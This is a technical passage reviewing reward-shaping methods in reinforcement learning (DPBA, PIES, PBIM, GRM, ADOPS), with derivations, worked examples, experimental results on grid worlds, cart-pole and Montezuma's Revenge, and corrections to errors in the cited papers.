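The 2015 paper's other main result, that the expected shaping reward equals the advice once the potential has settled, already suggested an error. An agent given that reward learns to maximise the task reward plus the advice, and arbitrary advice can change which policy is best. Harutyunyan and colleagues themselves warned that adding the advice directly "will lose some optimal policies". DPBA has the same fault once its potential has settled, because it gives the same expected reward.

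A task with one state and two actions shows the effect. "Go" ends the episode with a reward of 1. "Stay" returns the agent to the same state with no task reward, but the advice assigns this action 1 each time. Let γ = 0.9. For an agent that always stays, the potential of staying satisfies Φ = −1 + 0.9Φ, so it settles at −10. The shaping reward for each stay is then 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, which equals the advice.

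| Action | Task value | Potential | Shaped value | Shaped value plus potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, now and at every later step | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Go | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Plain greedy choice picks "stay" and never collects the task reward. Adding the current potential back restores the correct ranking.

An agent that starts with the right policy doesn't keep it. If the agent plans to go at the next step, staying once has a task value of 0.9 and a potential of −1, so its shaped value is 1.9, compared with 1 for going at once. Any advice above 0.1 for staying is enough to cause this, so the advice can be smaller than the task reward.

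The same example shows why the 2015 calculation looked convincing. Suppose the potential starts at zero, β = 0.5, and the agent stays at every step. DPBA's formulas then give a shaping reward at step k, counting from 0, of

1 − 1.45 × 0.95^k.

The first shaping reward is −0.45, the first eight are all negative, and later ones approach 1. Their discounted sum from step 0 is exactly −Φ_0 = 0, as Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated. But after 100 steps the negative rewards are in the past, and an agent that keeps staying can expect a further discounted sum of about 9.9. The condition on the learning rates makes the problem worse because it lets the potential settle before the Q-values have changed much, so the early negative rewards hardly affect what the agent learns.

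Even the good advice in the 20 by 20 grid should eventually lead the agent to delay reaching the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and the agent is one step away from it. Moving into the goal earns 1 from the task and 1 from the advice, for a total of 2. Stepping back, returning and then finishing earns 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × 2, or about 2.95. Once the potential has settled, an agent with DPBA should therefore prefer to delay, just like an agent that receives the advice as a plain bonus. The agents in the experiment did not delay, probably because 100 episodes were too few for the potentials and Q-values to settle.

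### Bad advice on a grid of four squares

Behboudian and colleagues first repeated the two original experiments, using a version of the pole task limited to 200 steps. As before, agents with DPBA and good advice learned faster than agents without advice.

They then tested bad advice on a 2 by 2 grid, where the route from the start to the goal takes three moves. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, every other move gave 0, and episodes ended after at most 100 steps. The advice gave 1 for moves away from the goal. The agents used Sarsa with γ = 0.3, and all Q-values and potentials started at zero. They ran each method 50 times.

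Agents with DPBA did not learn the shortest route. To rule out a lack of exploration as the cause, Behboudian and colleagues raised the initial share of random actions from 10% to 30% and then 50%, but the agents still failed. They found the shortest route with the corrected rule, which adds the current potential when the agent chooses an action.

The corrected formula predicts this failure. On the square next to the goal, the last move earns 1. Once the potential has settled, an advised move away also earns 1 on average, and the agent can go on to earn more, so it has a reason never to finish.

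The corrected method has a different weakness. When Behboudian and colleagues replaced the bad advice with advice to move towards the goal, agents with corrected DPBA still found the shortest route, but they took longer to find it than agents without advice.

### Why the correction makes good advice unhelpful

*Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the paper, explains the delay by comparing old and new potentials. The stored Q-values contain potentials from earlier updates, but the agent adds the latest potential when it chooses an action. With good advice, the potentials of recommended actions start at zero and keep falling. The latest potential is therefore lower than the ones in the Q-value, and the sum makes the recommended action look worse than it is.

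In their experiment, the potential of the final move into the goal was −0.29 after 10 episodes and −0.84 after 20, and then settled near −1. The potential of the first move changed more slowly, from −0.09 after 10 episodes to −0.92 after 50. The agents began to find the shortest route only when these changes had become small, after about 50 episodes. This is the same problem of old potentials in the Q-table, except that the potentials here also differ between actions.

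A short derivation from the update rules shows that the delay is not an accident of this grid. Let Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a), the sum that the corrected agent uses to choose. Putting the DPBA reward into the Sarsa update gives

change in Q'(s,a) = α[r + γQ'(s',a') − Q'(s,a)] + change in Φ(s,a),

as long as the next state and action differ from the current ones. The first term on the right is ordinary Sarsa with the task reward alone. The advice enters only through the second term, and it pushes in the wrong direction.

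For example, suppose both tables start at zero, β = 0.1, and the agent tries a recommended action that earns no task reward. The shaping reward is 0, so the Q-value stays at 0, but the potential falls to −0.1. The sum of Q-value and potential is now −0.1 for the recommended action and still 0 for untried actions. The next time the agent acts greedily in that state, it avoids the recommended action. If the advice is bad, this initial push helps by steering the agent away from the bad actions.

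A program could remove the push by subtracting each change in Φ(s,a) from the stored Q-value. As with dynamic state potentials, this would also remove the guidance. DPBA's potentials start at zero, so the agent would behave exactly like a Sarsa agent that had never received advice. Corrected DPBA preserves the optimal policy by cancelling the advice, which then influences the agent only through the temporary errors.

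### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues proposed another method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward only. It also learns Φ from the negated advice, as in DPBA, but uses it only to choose actions. A greedy agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

The minus sign turns the negative potentials of recommended actions into a bonus. Learning Φ from the advice itself and adding ξΦ would have the same effect. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, so a larger C keeps the advice in use longer.

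The guarantee follows from the convergence of ordinary Sarsa. While ξ is positive, the advice biases the policy, and the Q-table estimates the task return under that biased policy. Once ξ reaches 0, learning depends only on the task reward and the current Q-table, and Sarsa can converge from any starting table. If the agent also meets the usual convergence conditions and gradually becomes greedy, it reaches an optimal policy however bad the advice was.

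Behboudian and colleagues write the optimal policy in PIES as the greedy choice for Q*(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a), but this is true in general only at the end of the schedule, when ξ reaches zero and the bias is gone. A fixed state potential, by contrast, leaves the optimal policy unchanged throughout training.

Bad advice can determine the agent's behavior for most of that schedule. In the example with "stay" and "go", γ = 0.9 and an agent that always stays has a potential of −10 for staying. It compares 0 + 10ξ for staying with 1 for going, so it keeps staying until ξ falls below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the potential is −100 and ξ has to fall below 0.01. The long-term value of repeated advice can be much larger than a single task reward, so the advice may still determine what the agent does when its weight is small.

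### How PIES performed

On the 2 by 2 grid, agents with PIES found the shortest route even with bad advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 for C, where a smaller C makes the bias decay faster. C = 5 worked best with bad advice and C = 50 with good advice. Even with bad advice and C = 50, the agents recovered soon after the bias disappeared. Good advice made learning only slightly faster, because agents without advice solved this tiny task in few episodes.

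The benefit was clearer in three larger tasks: the 20 by 20 grid, cart-pole, and Mountain Car, which the journal version added. With good advice, PIES agents learned faster than both plain Sarsa agents and agents using corrected DPBA.

| Task | Runs | Values of C tried | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 grid | 50 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Pole on a cart | 30 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |
| Mountain Car | 20 | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 500 |

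These results come from the best settings for each method, and PIES had one more setting to tune than the other methods. The larger tasks used only good advice, so the evidence that PIES recovers from bad advice comes from the four-square grid and the convergence argument. The comparison also left out the original DPBA, so it is unclear whether PIES gains as much from good advice as that unsafe method does.

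PIES resembles a method that did well in Knox and Stone's comparison of ways to use human feedback. That method adds a model of the trainer's feedback to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action, and the model's weight also fades. The main difference is that Knox and Stone's model predicts the immediate feedback for an action, while Φ in PIES also includes the advice the agent can expect later. Behboudian and colleagues consider the PIES approach more general, since an action may be worth taking mainly because it leads to states where the advice is useful. Including later advice also makes the total bias harder to predict, as the "stay" example shows.

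The fading schedule does not suit every kind of extra reward. When *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* applied it to an exploration bonus in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, performance fell sharply as the weight approached zero.

### Deciding during training whether to follow the advice

To choose C well, a designer has to know how good the advice is, but usually can't know this before training. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) lets the agent find out as it learns. At the start of each episode, the agent uses the returns from past episodes to decide whether to follow the policy it has learned from the task reward or the one it has learned from the advice.

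This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. Standard bandit methods assume each option's average reward stays the same, but here the agent's own policy should improve with practice. Advice that quickly leads to a mediocre result may therefore look best early on, and the agent may then get too little practice to discover something better.

Satsangi and Behboudian propose three rules that allow for this.

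- Lazy PIES picks either policy with equal probability until the average return from following the advice falls below that of the agent's own policy. It then drops the advice for good.
- Racing PIES also picks with equal probability, but drops the advice only when an optimistic estimate of its future return is lower than a cautious estimate for the agent's own policy.
- UCB-PIES always picks the policy with the higher optimistic estimate, using an upper confidence bound (UCB), which is more generous to options the agent has tried less often.

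Racing PIES and UCB-PIES predict future returns by fitting a small neural network to past returns. The network's weights cannot be negative, so it never predicts that a policy's returns will fall with more training.

The most informative test used advice that was helpful but suboptimal. On a 20 by 20 grid, it led agents to an easier exit with a reward of 5 instead of the goal, which had a reward of 100. Each step had a reward of −0.1. A standard ε-greedy bandit kept following the advice. Agents with UCB-PIES found the goal almost as quickly as agents without advice, and those with racing PIES also found it but took longer. With good advice, all three new rules sped up learning. With advice to move away from the goal, agents using these rules recovered quickly, and those with lazy PIES stopped following the advice almost at once.

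Satsangi and Behboudian also tested DQN agents with advice from other DQN agents that had already learned the task. In a pole-balancing task, agents using any of the three rules learned faster than agents without advice, and UCB-PIES was fastest. UCB-PIES, the only rule they tested in the video game Pong, also reduced the number of episodes needed there.

Lazy and racing PIES never drop the agent's own policy and are meant to drop any suboptimal advice, so their safety still depends on the agent eventually ignoring such advice. Satsangi and Behboudian acknowledge that lazy PIES can also drop good advice after an unlucky episode.

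UCB-PIES never permanently drops either policy, so it depends more on its predictions of future returns. Satsangi and Behboudian assume that the expected return of each policy never falls with practice, and that practising one policy doesn't affect the other. They call these assumptions strong. The second also conflicts with the purpose of the method, which is for the agent to improve its own policy by learning from the episodes in which it follows the advice.

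## Exploration bonuses that are paid back within the episode

The advice in DPBA and PIES comes from a person or another agent. An agent can also give itself extra reward for finding something new or surprising. Researchers call this extra reward an exploration bonus, and the wider practice intrinsic motivation. Like any other shaping reward, a bonus can lead the agent away from its task. Two related methods, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) and generalized reward matching (GRM), let the agent collect bonuses during an episode and subtract them before the episode ends.

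### Rewards for novelty and surprise

The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. For example, the agent receives 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s) in state s, where n(s) is the number of times it has visited s. Counts are of little use when the agent sees images, since it may never see exactly the same image twice. One alternative is a pseudo-count, which also includes visits to similar states. Another is to train a network to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and use the size of its prediction error as the bonus. This error tends to be large where the agent has little experience.

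*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) proposed a different prediction problem. Its method, RND, uses a target network with fixed random weights and a predictor network that learns to reproduce the target's output on observations the agent has seen. The bonus is the predictor's squared error. The predictor is accurate only on observations like those it has trained on, so a large error is a sign of novelty.

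In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of actions apart, agents trained by PPO with the RND bonus scored an average of 8,152. Agents without a bonus scored 2,497, and the average human score is 4,753.

### The noisy TV

Prediction error is also high for things that nobody can predict. In the noisy-TV problem, an agent that earns a bonus for prediction error may stay in front of a television showing random static, because it never learns to predict the next picture.

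Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, built a literal version of it. Their agent had to cross a nine-room maze to reach a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned the task after long training.

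The problem also arose in the RND experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, which had no television. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. Agents rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation moved back and forth between two rooms, because they could not predict whether the next step would cross the boundary. Their average score was 400.

RND avoids this trap because the target's output depends only on the observation. Once both rooms are familiar, it no longer matters that the agent cannot predict which one comes next. But a television that keeps showing new pictures still provides new observations. Hou, An and Du (2025) tested such a case in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* by adding an action to Mountain Car that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured coverage as the percentage of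 bins the agent visited. Over five runs, adding the noisy action reduced coverage from 45.5% to 28.0% with RND, and from 90.9% to 12.8% with an earlier curiosity bonus that predicts only features related to the agent's own actions.

Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress, measured as the drop in a model's prediction error after its latest update. A model can't keep getting better at predicting static, so the bonus for watching it should disappear. With this bonus, adding noise reduced coverage only from 76.5% to 67.0%, though several other methods covered more without noise.

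### Delaying the goal to collect more bonus

An exploration bonus can reward an agent for wasting time even when the task has no noise to attract it. One example is DoorKey, a small MiniGrid task in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal that gives a reward of 1. Forbes and colleagues added a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its current square in the episode, whether or not it had the key.

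Suppose the agent can finish now and earn 1, or wait t steps and earn γ^t. If it has visited its square n times, waiting pays when

1 − γ^t < α/(n+1) + γα/(n+2) + … + γ^(t−1) α/(n+t).

The left side is the loss from the delay, and the right side is the bonus collected while waiting. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent loses 0.005 by waiting one step, so it gains overall by waiting on any square it has visited at most three times. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent never gains by waiting, by this inequality. The counts restart in every episode, so more training doesn't make the bonus fade.

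A designer could lower α until the delays stop, but a smaller bonus may also be less useful, and there is no general guarantee that any particular value is small enough.

### Two leftover terms that cancel

The discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards telescope to γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t. Forbes and colleagues require that the expected value of this expression not depend on the current action. Most earlier methods met this condition by making each term's expected value independent of the action. PBIM lets both terms depend on the action, in ways that cancel.

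The method relies on the fact that any bonus is already a difference of potentials. Let F_t be the bonus at step t, and let U_t be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}.

If Φ_t = −U_t, the right-hand side is γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, the usual potential form. The program does not need the future bonuses in U_t, because it only adds F_t to the reward.

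This alone does not make the bonus safe. No bonuses remain after the episode, so Φ_N = −U_N = 0, and the leftover is −Φ_t = U_t. That is the sum of all future bonuses, which the agent can increase through its choice of action. PBIM therefore changes the final potential to

Φ_N = −U_0/γ^N.

The leftover from step t becomes

U_t − U_0/γ^t = −[F_0/γ^t + F_1/γ^(t−1) + … + F_{t−1}/γ].

The future bonuses appear in both terms and cancel, leaving only a deduction for bonuses the agent has already received. The agent's next action cannot change this deduction.

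### Paying everything back at the last step

In practice, PBIM pays each bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, N − 1. The shaping reward for that step is

−[γ^(0−(N−1)) F_0 + γ^(1−(N−1)) F_1 + … + γ^(−1) F_{N−2}].

The last step's own bonus does not appear, because the method adds and subtracts it at the same moment.

For example, in a three-step episode with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 and 2 on the first two steps, the discounted total of the bonuses is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. On the last step, the agent receives −(1/0.81 + 2/0.9) = −3.457, which discounts to −0.81 × 3.457 = −2.8 at the start of the episode.

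The agent gains nothing from changing its second action to get a different bonus. If that action earns a bonus of 2, the last step subtracts 3.457, so after the first step the agent can expect 2 − 0.9 × 3.457 = −1.111. If the action earns no bonus, the last step subtracts only 1/0.81 = 1.235, and the agent can still expect −0.9 × 1.235 = −1.111.

When an episode ends, PBIM subtracts every bonus the agent received, scaled up by a factor of 1/γ for each step since the agent received it. This scaling exactly offsets the discounting, so the present value of the subtraction is the same whenever the episode ends. The episode does have to end, because otherwise PBIM would never subtract the bonuses. If the learner discounts bonuses and task rewards at different rates, as the RND agents did, the scaling has to use the rate for bonuses.

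In the payback, the exponent of γ for the bonus from step i must be i − (N − 1). Both 2024 papers on PBIM use this exponent, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives i − N in its definition of the method. That version takes back 1/γ times the correct amount, which penalises the agent for collecting bonuses. In the example, it would subtract 3.841 instead of 3.457, leaving the agent with a discounted total of −0.311. This is probably a misprint, because the same paper has the correct power in its formula for GRM and in its discussion of long episodes.

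Bahrpeyma's review wrongly describes the PBIM potential as the expected future bonus under the current policy. The potential is minus the sum of the bonuses that actually follow. Differences between expected sums would not generally reproduce the actual bonus at each step.

### Bonuses that depend on later actions

The proof assumes that the bonus at one step does not depend on the agent's later actions. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* calls such a bonus future-agnostic. Visit counts and RND meet this condition, even though they depend on all of the agent's earlier actions. The proof also holds when the RND predictor changes during training, because the program subtracts the bonuses it actually gave.

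To see why the condition is needed, suppose a program sets the first step's bonus to 1 if the agent turns left on the second step and to 0 otherwise. When the agent chooses its second action, the first bonus is in the past but has yet to be subtracted, so turning left lowers the remaining discounted return by 1/γ. The bonus and the subtraction cancel over the whole episode, but not from the point where the agent chooses. Look-ahead advice has the same problem because it rewards an action one step before the agent takes it.

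The main practical exception is empowerment, a bonus for being in states where the agent's actions strongly influence what happens next. Its value depends partly on future actions, so the PBIM guarantee does not cover it.

### Subtracting the average bonus

Most exploration bonuses are positive, so PBIM gives small rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end. Early in training, an agent may learn that the places it reaches late in an episode are bad and those it reaches early are good, which is the opposite of what it should learn in a task with a distant goal.

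Forbes and colleagues therefore added a normalised version, which subtracts a running average, F̄, from each bonus before adding it to the reward. The last step then cancels these adjusted bonuses. If F̄ is 1.5 in the three-step example, the first two steps give −0.5 and 0.5, and the last gives about 0.06 instead of −3.457.

They argue that the shaping reward now averages zero at every step, including the last. This is true if the average bonus is the same throughout the episode. If early bonuses are reliably lower than later ones, as in the example, the shaping reward at the last step is slightly positive on average, because discounting gives early bonuses more weight there.

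The potential printed with the normalised version in both 2024 papers is wrong for the last step, so it is better to implement that version from its reward formula. Using the printed potential would leave a discounted total of −γ^N F̄/(1 − γ), which depends on the length of the episode and, with positive bonuses, would favour longer episodes. Setting the potential to minus the discounted sum of the adjusted bonuses corrects the error.

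### Earlier repayment with GRM

GRM allows the program to take back a bonus before the end of the episode. A matching function m(t, i), with values between 0 and 1, sets the share of the bonus from step i that the program subtracts at step t. The shaping reward is

F_t − [γ^(0−t) F_0 m(t,0) + γ^(1−t) F_1 m(t,1) + … + F_t m(t,t)].

The matching function's shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and m(t, i) must be zero whenever i is later than t, so that the program never subtracts a bonus before adding it. If the bonus is also future-agnostic, the leftover from any step depends only on past bonuses, as in PBIM.

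*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* tests a family of matching functions with a delay, D. These functions subtract each bonus D steps after adding it, or at the last step if that comes sooner. With D = 0, the shaping reward is always zero. If D is at least N − 1, the method is the same as PBIM. The table shows the shaping rewards for the three-step example.

| Step | Bonus | PBIM | PBIM, normalised with F̄ = 1.5 | GRM with D = 1 |
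|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 − 1/0.9 = 0.889 |
| Last | any | −3.457 | 0.062 | −2/0.9 = −2.222 |
| Discounted total | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRM with D = 1 adds F_t − F_{t−1}/γ to the reward, which is look-back advice with the bonus in place of the action potential. Its potential is the previous bonus divided by γ. The paper gives the current bonus divided by γ, which is one step off. GRM also drops the last step's bonus, which is the final correction that look-back advice needs. The paper's reward formula for the delay family handles this correctly, but its definition of the matching function has "greater than" where it needs "greater than or equal to". Under the definition as written, GRM would never take back the bonus from step N − D.

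### Does GRM cover every safe potential?

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also states a theorem that GRM can reproduce every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies, and Bahrpeyma repeats this conclusion. As stated, the theorem is false. GRM subtracts every bonus in full, so the discounted sum of its shaping rewards over an episode is always zero. For ordinary shaping with a terminal potential of zero, that sum is −Φ(s_0). In a one-step episode that starts in a state with potential 5, ordinary shaping therefore adds −5 to the reward, while GRM adds 0.

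The proof fails at the last step of the episode because it divides by 1 − m(t,t), which is zero there. The program can subtract the last step's bonus only at that same step, so the first matching condition forces m(t,t) to be 1.

This gap makes no practical difference, because −Φ(s_0) does not depend on what the agent does. Adding Φ(s_0) to the first shaping reward brings the total to zero, and GRM can then reproduce the adjusted rewards. PBIM can too, because it changes only the last reward, to make the total zero, and so leaves shaping rewards that already total zero unchanged. PBIM can therefore produce any shaping reward that GRM can, starting from some other future-agnostic bonus. GRM is still useful because it gives the designer a simple way to choose when to take a bonus back. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* proves that some shaping rewards outside this class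 also preserve the optimal policies.

### A learner that forgets its debt

Both methods leave an offset that depends on the bonuses the agent has already received. A Q-table indexed only by the current state cannot represent this offset, so the bootstrapping error from look-back advice occurs here too.

In the two-step example from look-back advice, a bonus of 1 for going left has the same effect as the wrong advice. The last step deducts 1 from the reward after left and 0 after right, but a one-step learner subtracts the average deduction from the values of both actions, so it prefers left, the worse action. Normalising the bonuses doesn't help, because it lowers both bonuses by the same amount.

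This error can also make an agent avoid its goal. If the average deduction at the end of an episode is larger than the goal reward, the table has a negative value for finishing, and waiting seems to postpone the loss. The table entry does not reflect that the deduction compounds with each step the agent waits.

The same remedies apply. The learner can receive the accumulated debt as an input, or it can learn from complete returns. A network with memory might also learn to track the debt.

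### DoorKey

The DoorKey experiments used an 8 by 8 grid, with a new layout and a limit of 640 steps for each episode. The agent could see at most a 7 by 7 area in front of it. It learned with PPO, using a network with an LSTM layer for memory. Each setting ran for a total of 10 million steps across 16 parallel copies of the environment. The table gives results for the weakest bonus, where the agent should rarely benefit from delaying, and the strongest, where it should often benefit. "Time" is the number of steps, in millions, before the average episode length fell below its final value.

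| Method | Time, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Final episode length | Time, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Final episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 | 35.9 | Did not learn | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 | 37.1 | Did not learn | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.39 | 36.2 | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 8.71 | 36.9 | 1.67 | 37.5 |
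| GRM, D = 10 | 1.01 | 37.4 | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |

Agents that received the strong bonus directly took about 25 steps longer to reach the goal than the best agents, which is consistent with the inequality for delays. Agents trained using GRM with D = 10 had almost none of this delay and learned about five times as fast.

Normalised PBIM also learned quickly, but its final episodes were still about 14 steps longer than those with GRM. Both methods have the same optimal policy, so the PBIM agent had not finished learning it, probably because of the long delay before the bonuses are cancelled. Forbes and colleagues consider this delay useful early in training because it keeps the agent from learning too soon that the bonuses are worthless overall, but it can also prolong suboptimal behaviour later.

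With D = 1, the method subtracts each bonus almost immediately after the agent receives it. If neighbouring squares have similar bonuses of about F, the shaping reward is roughly −F(1 − γ)/γ, a small penalty for staying where bonuses are high. Normalising the bonuses turns this penalty into a small reward where bonuses are below average, so the agent gains slightly by staying in familiar areas. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* uses these biases to explain why normalisation helped with D = 1 at γ = 0.995 but not at γ = 0.99.

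That explanation is plausible, but the results may also be due to chance. The papers report variation among the parallel environments, not among repeated training runs, so their significance tests do not measure how much results would vary between runs. At a middle setting of α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, unnormalised GRM with D = 1 failed to learn, but it found the shortest routes at α = 0.025.

### Cliff Walking

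The Cliff Walking experiment tested whether the methods could keep an unneeded bonus from harming the agent. The agent starts in one corner of a grid and must reach the other end of the same row, but the squares between are a cliff. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, falling off gives −100 and ends the episode, and reaching the goal gives 100. The shortest route takes 13 moves.

The agents used tabular Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and an RND bonus. Forbes and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 1,000 and made the predictor learn very slowly so that the bonus would not fade. In their first experiment, with 10 runs of 4,000 episodes, agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM did not learn to reach the goal. Agents with normalised PBIM did as well as agents with no bonus. Unnormalised PBIM may have failed because it subtracts large amounts of earlier bonus, and the table does not record how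 much is still to be subtracted. Normalising makes these subtractions much smaller.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* repeated the test with 5,000 episodes, a faster decline in random actions, and GRM. Agents without a bonus found the shortest route after about 500 episodes, while agents with plain RND took about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. In final tests without random actions, only agents with no bonus and those using GRM with D = 1 took the shortest route in all 10 runs. Normalised PBIM and normalised GRM with D = 10 came close but made occasional detours.

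A longer version, on a 4 by 50 grid, was meant to show that PBIM can help when the goal is hard to find. In the first paper, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more after 10,000 episodes than agents without a bonus, but no method produced a stable policy, and average returns stayed below −100. In the second paper, with the same listed settings, all eight kinds of agent learned to reach the goal by nearly the shortest route. Agents with no bonus were among the best, so this task is weak evidence that PBIM speeds up exploration.

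### The cost of long episodes

The penalty that cancels an early bonus at the end of an episode grows exponentially with the episode's length. At γ = 0.99, a bonus from the first step of a 1,000-step episode leads to a final penalty 1/0.99^999, or about 23,000, times as large.

| Episode length | PBIM multiplier for the first bonus, γ = 0.99 | The same, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 steps | 1.4 | 1.2 |
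| 640 steps | 615 | 25 |
| 1,000 steps | 23,000 | 150 |
| 4,500 steps | 4 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^9 |

A trained DoorKey agent finishes in about 37 steps, so the amount deducted from its reward is little more than the bonus it received. An untrained agent often reaches the 640-step limit.

These multipliers do not affect the optimal policy, because discounting cancels them exactly, but the learner has to fit the undiscounted numbers. A steady bonus of 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of only about 1, yet PBIM subtracts about 23,000 at the last step. A goal reward of 1 at that step is negligible by comparison. Normalising removes the average bonus but not the variation around it, so a first bonus that is 0.01 above average still adds about 230 to the amount subtracted.

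Such deductions stopped PBIM agents from learning Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can last 4,500 steps. GRM with a fixed delay of D steps avoids multipliers that grow with episode length, because it scales each bonus by at most 1/γ^D when subtracting it. For D = 10 and γ = 0.99, that limit is about 1.1.

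## Bonuses corrected with the agent's own value estimates

In Montezuma's Revenge, even GRM with a short delay did worse than a plain RND bonus. Forbes and colleagues then developed *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (ADOPS), which adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions look best, whereas GRM takes every bonus back. ADOPS checks for this using the agent's own estimates of future task reward and future bonus.

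### A weaker condition for safety

PBIM and GRM make the expected return from the bonus equal for all the actions the agent can take at a given step. This is sufficient to preserve the optimal policies, but it isn't necessary. Shaping also preserves them if, in every state, two conditions hold for the sum of task return and bonus return:

- All actions that are optimal for the task have the same sum.
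- Every other action has a lower sum.

The table compares a bonus that meets both conditions with one that meets neither, in a state with three actions that each end the episode.

| Action | Task reward | Safe bonus | Sum | Unsafe bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| Second | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 15 |

The safe bonus is largest for the worst action, but the difference is too small to make that action attractive. PBIM and GRM would remove this bonus entirely because it falls on the last step of an episode.

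The first condition is stricter than most designers need. If a bonus breaks the tie between two equally good actions, the agent loses no task reward by always taking the one with the larger bonus. Forbes and colleagues include the condition to preserve the whole set of optimal policies.

The 2025 paper proves that ADOPS allows shaping rewards for which no potential gives an action-independent return. A short argument, different from the paper's proof, shows that such rewards can preserve the optimal policies in any task with at least one suboptimal action. Suppose the shaping reward is 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action. This leaves the return of optimal policies unchanged and lowers the return of policies that take suboptimal actions, so the optimal policies stay the same even though the return from shaping depends on the action.

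This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, which concerns safety under every transition function. The reward of 0 or −1 depends on knowing which actions are optimal under one particular transition function, and it could do harm under another.

### How ADOPS corrects a bonus

ADOPS needs separate critics for the task reward and the bonus, which RND agents already have. V_E and Q_E are the task values of the current state and action, and V_I is a state's value in terms of future bonuses. After each action, the program works as follows.

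1. It adds the bonus just received, F, to the discounted bonus value of the next state, γV_I(s'). This estimates the bonus return of the action.
2. It calculates how far the action's total value falls short of the state's total value: G = [V_E + V_I(s)] − [Q_E + F + γV_I(s')].
3. If the action is worse for the task than the agent's usual behaviour (Q_E < V_E), the correction is F_2 = min(0, G − ε), where ε is a small positive number.
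4. Otherwise, the correction is F_2 = max(0, G).
5. The agent trains on the task reward plus F + F_2.

Suppose a state has a task value of 8 and a bonus value of 3, for a total of 11. An action with a task value of 7 and a bonus return of 5 has a total of 12, so it looks better than the agent's usual behaviour even though it is worse for the task. The first branch subtracts 1 + ε, which brings the action's total just below 11. If the action's bonus return were 2, its total would be 9, and the program would change nothing.

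The second branch protects actions that are good for the task. An action with a task value of 9 and a bonus return of 1 has a total of 10, so the program adds 1 to reach 11. If the bonus return were 4, the total would be 13 and the program would not change it.

These formulas come in two versions. The ideal version uses the true optimal values, though an agent that knew them would not need a bonus. It defines V_I as the largest bonus return available to an agent that follows an optimal policy for the task. In the table above, this makes the state's total 10 + 3 = 13. The ideal correction leaves the safe bonus unchanged. For the unsafe bonus, it adds 2 to the first action and subtracts 2 + ε from the third, so the sums become 13, 13 and 13 − ε.

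The practical version replaces the optimal values with the two critics' estimates of the current policy's values. The formula in the extended abstract of *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* uses the bonus value of the next action instead of V_I(s'). The two quantities have the same average if the agent chooses the next action from its current policy.

### Where training can settle

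Bahrpeyma writes that the correction enforces the two conditions at every step. This is true of the ideal version, but the practical version only compares each action with the agent's current average. Suppose an agent chooses equally often among three actions with task rewards of 10, 9 and 2 and bonuses of 0, 5 and 1. The state's total is 7 + 2 = 9. The first two actions are both better than average for the task and have totals of 10 and 14, so the program leaves them alone. For the moment, the second-best action looks best. (This example and the ones below apply the paper's formulas to cases small enough to check by hand.)

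The practical correction also changes whenever the policy does, so there is no single shaped task whose optimal policies one could compare with the original ones. The proof is instead about where training can end. It assumes that a converged agent follows only stable policies. A policy is unstable if the agent could change one action in one state such that

- under the old policy, the new action looks at least as good as the policy itself, and
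- under the new policy, the old action looks strictly worse.

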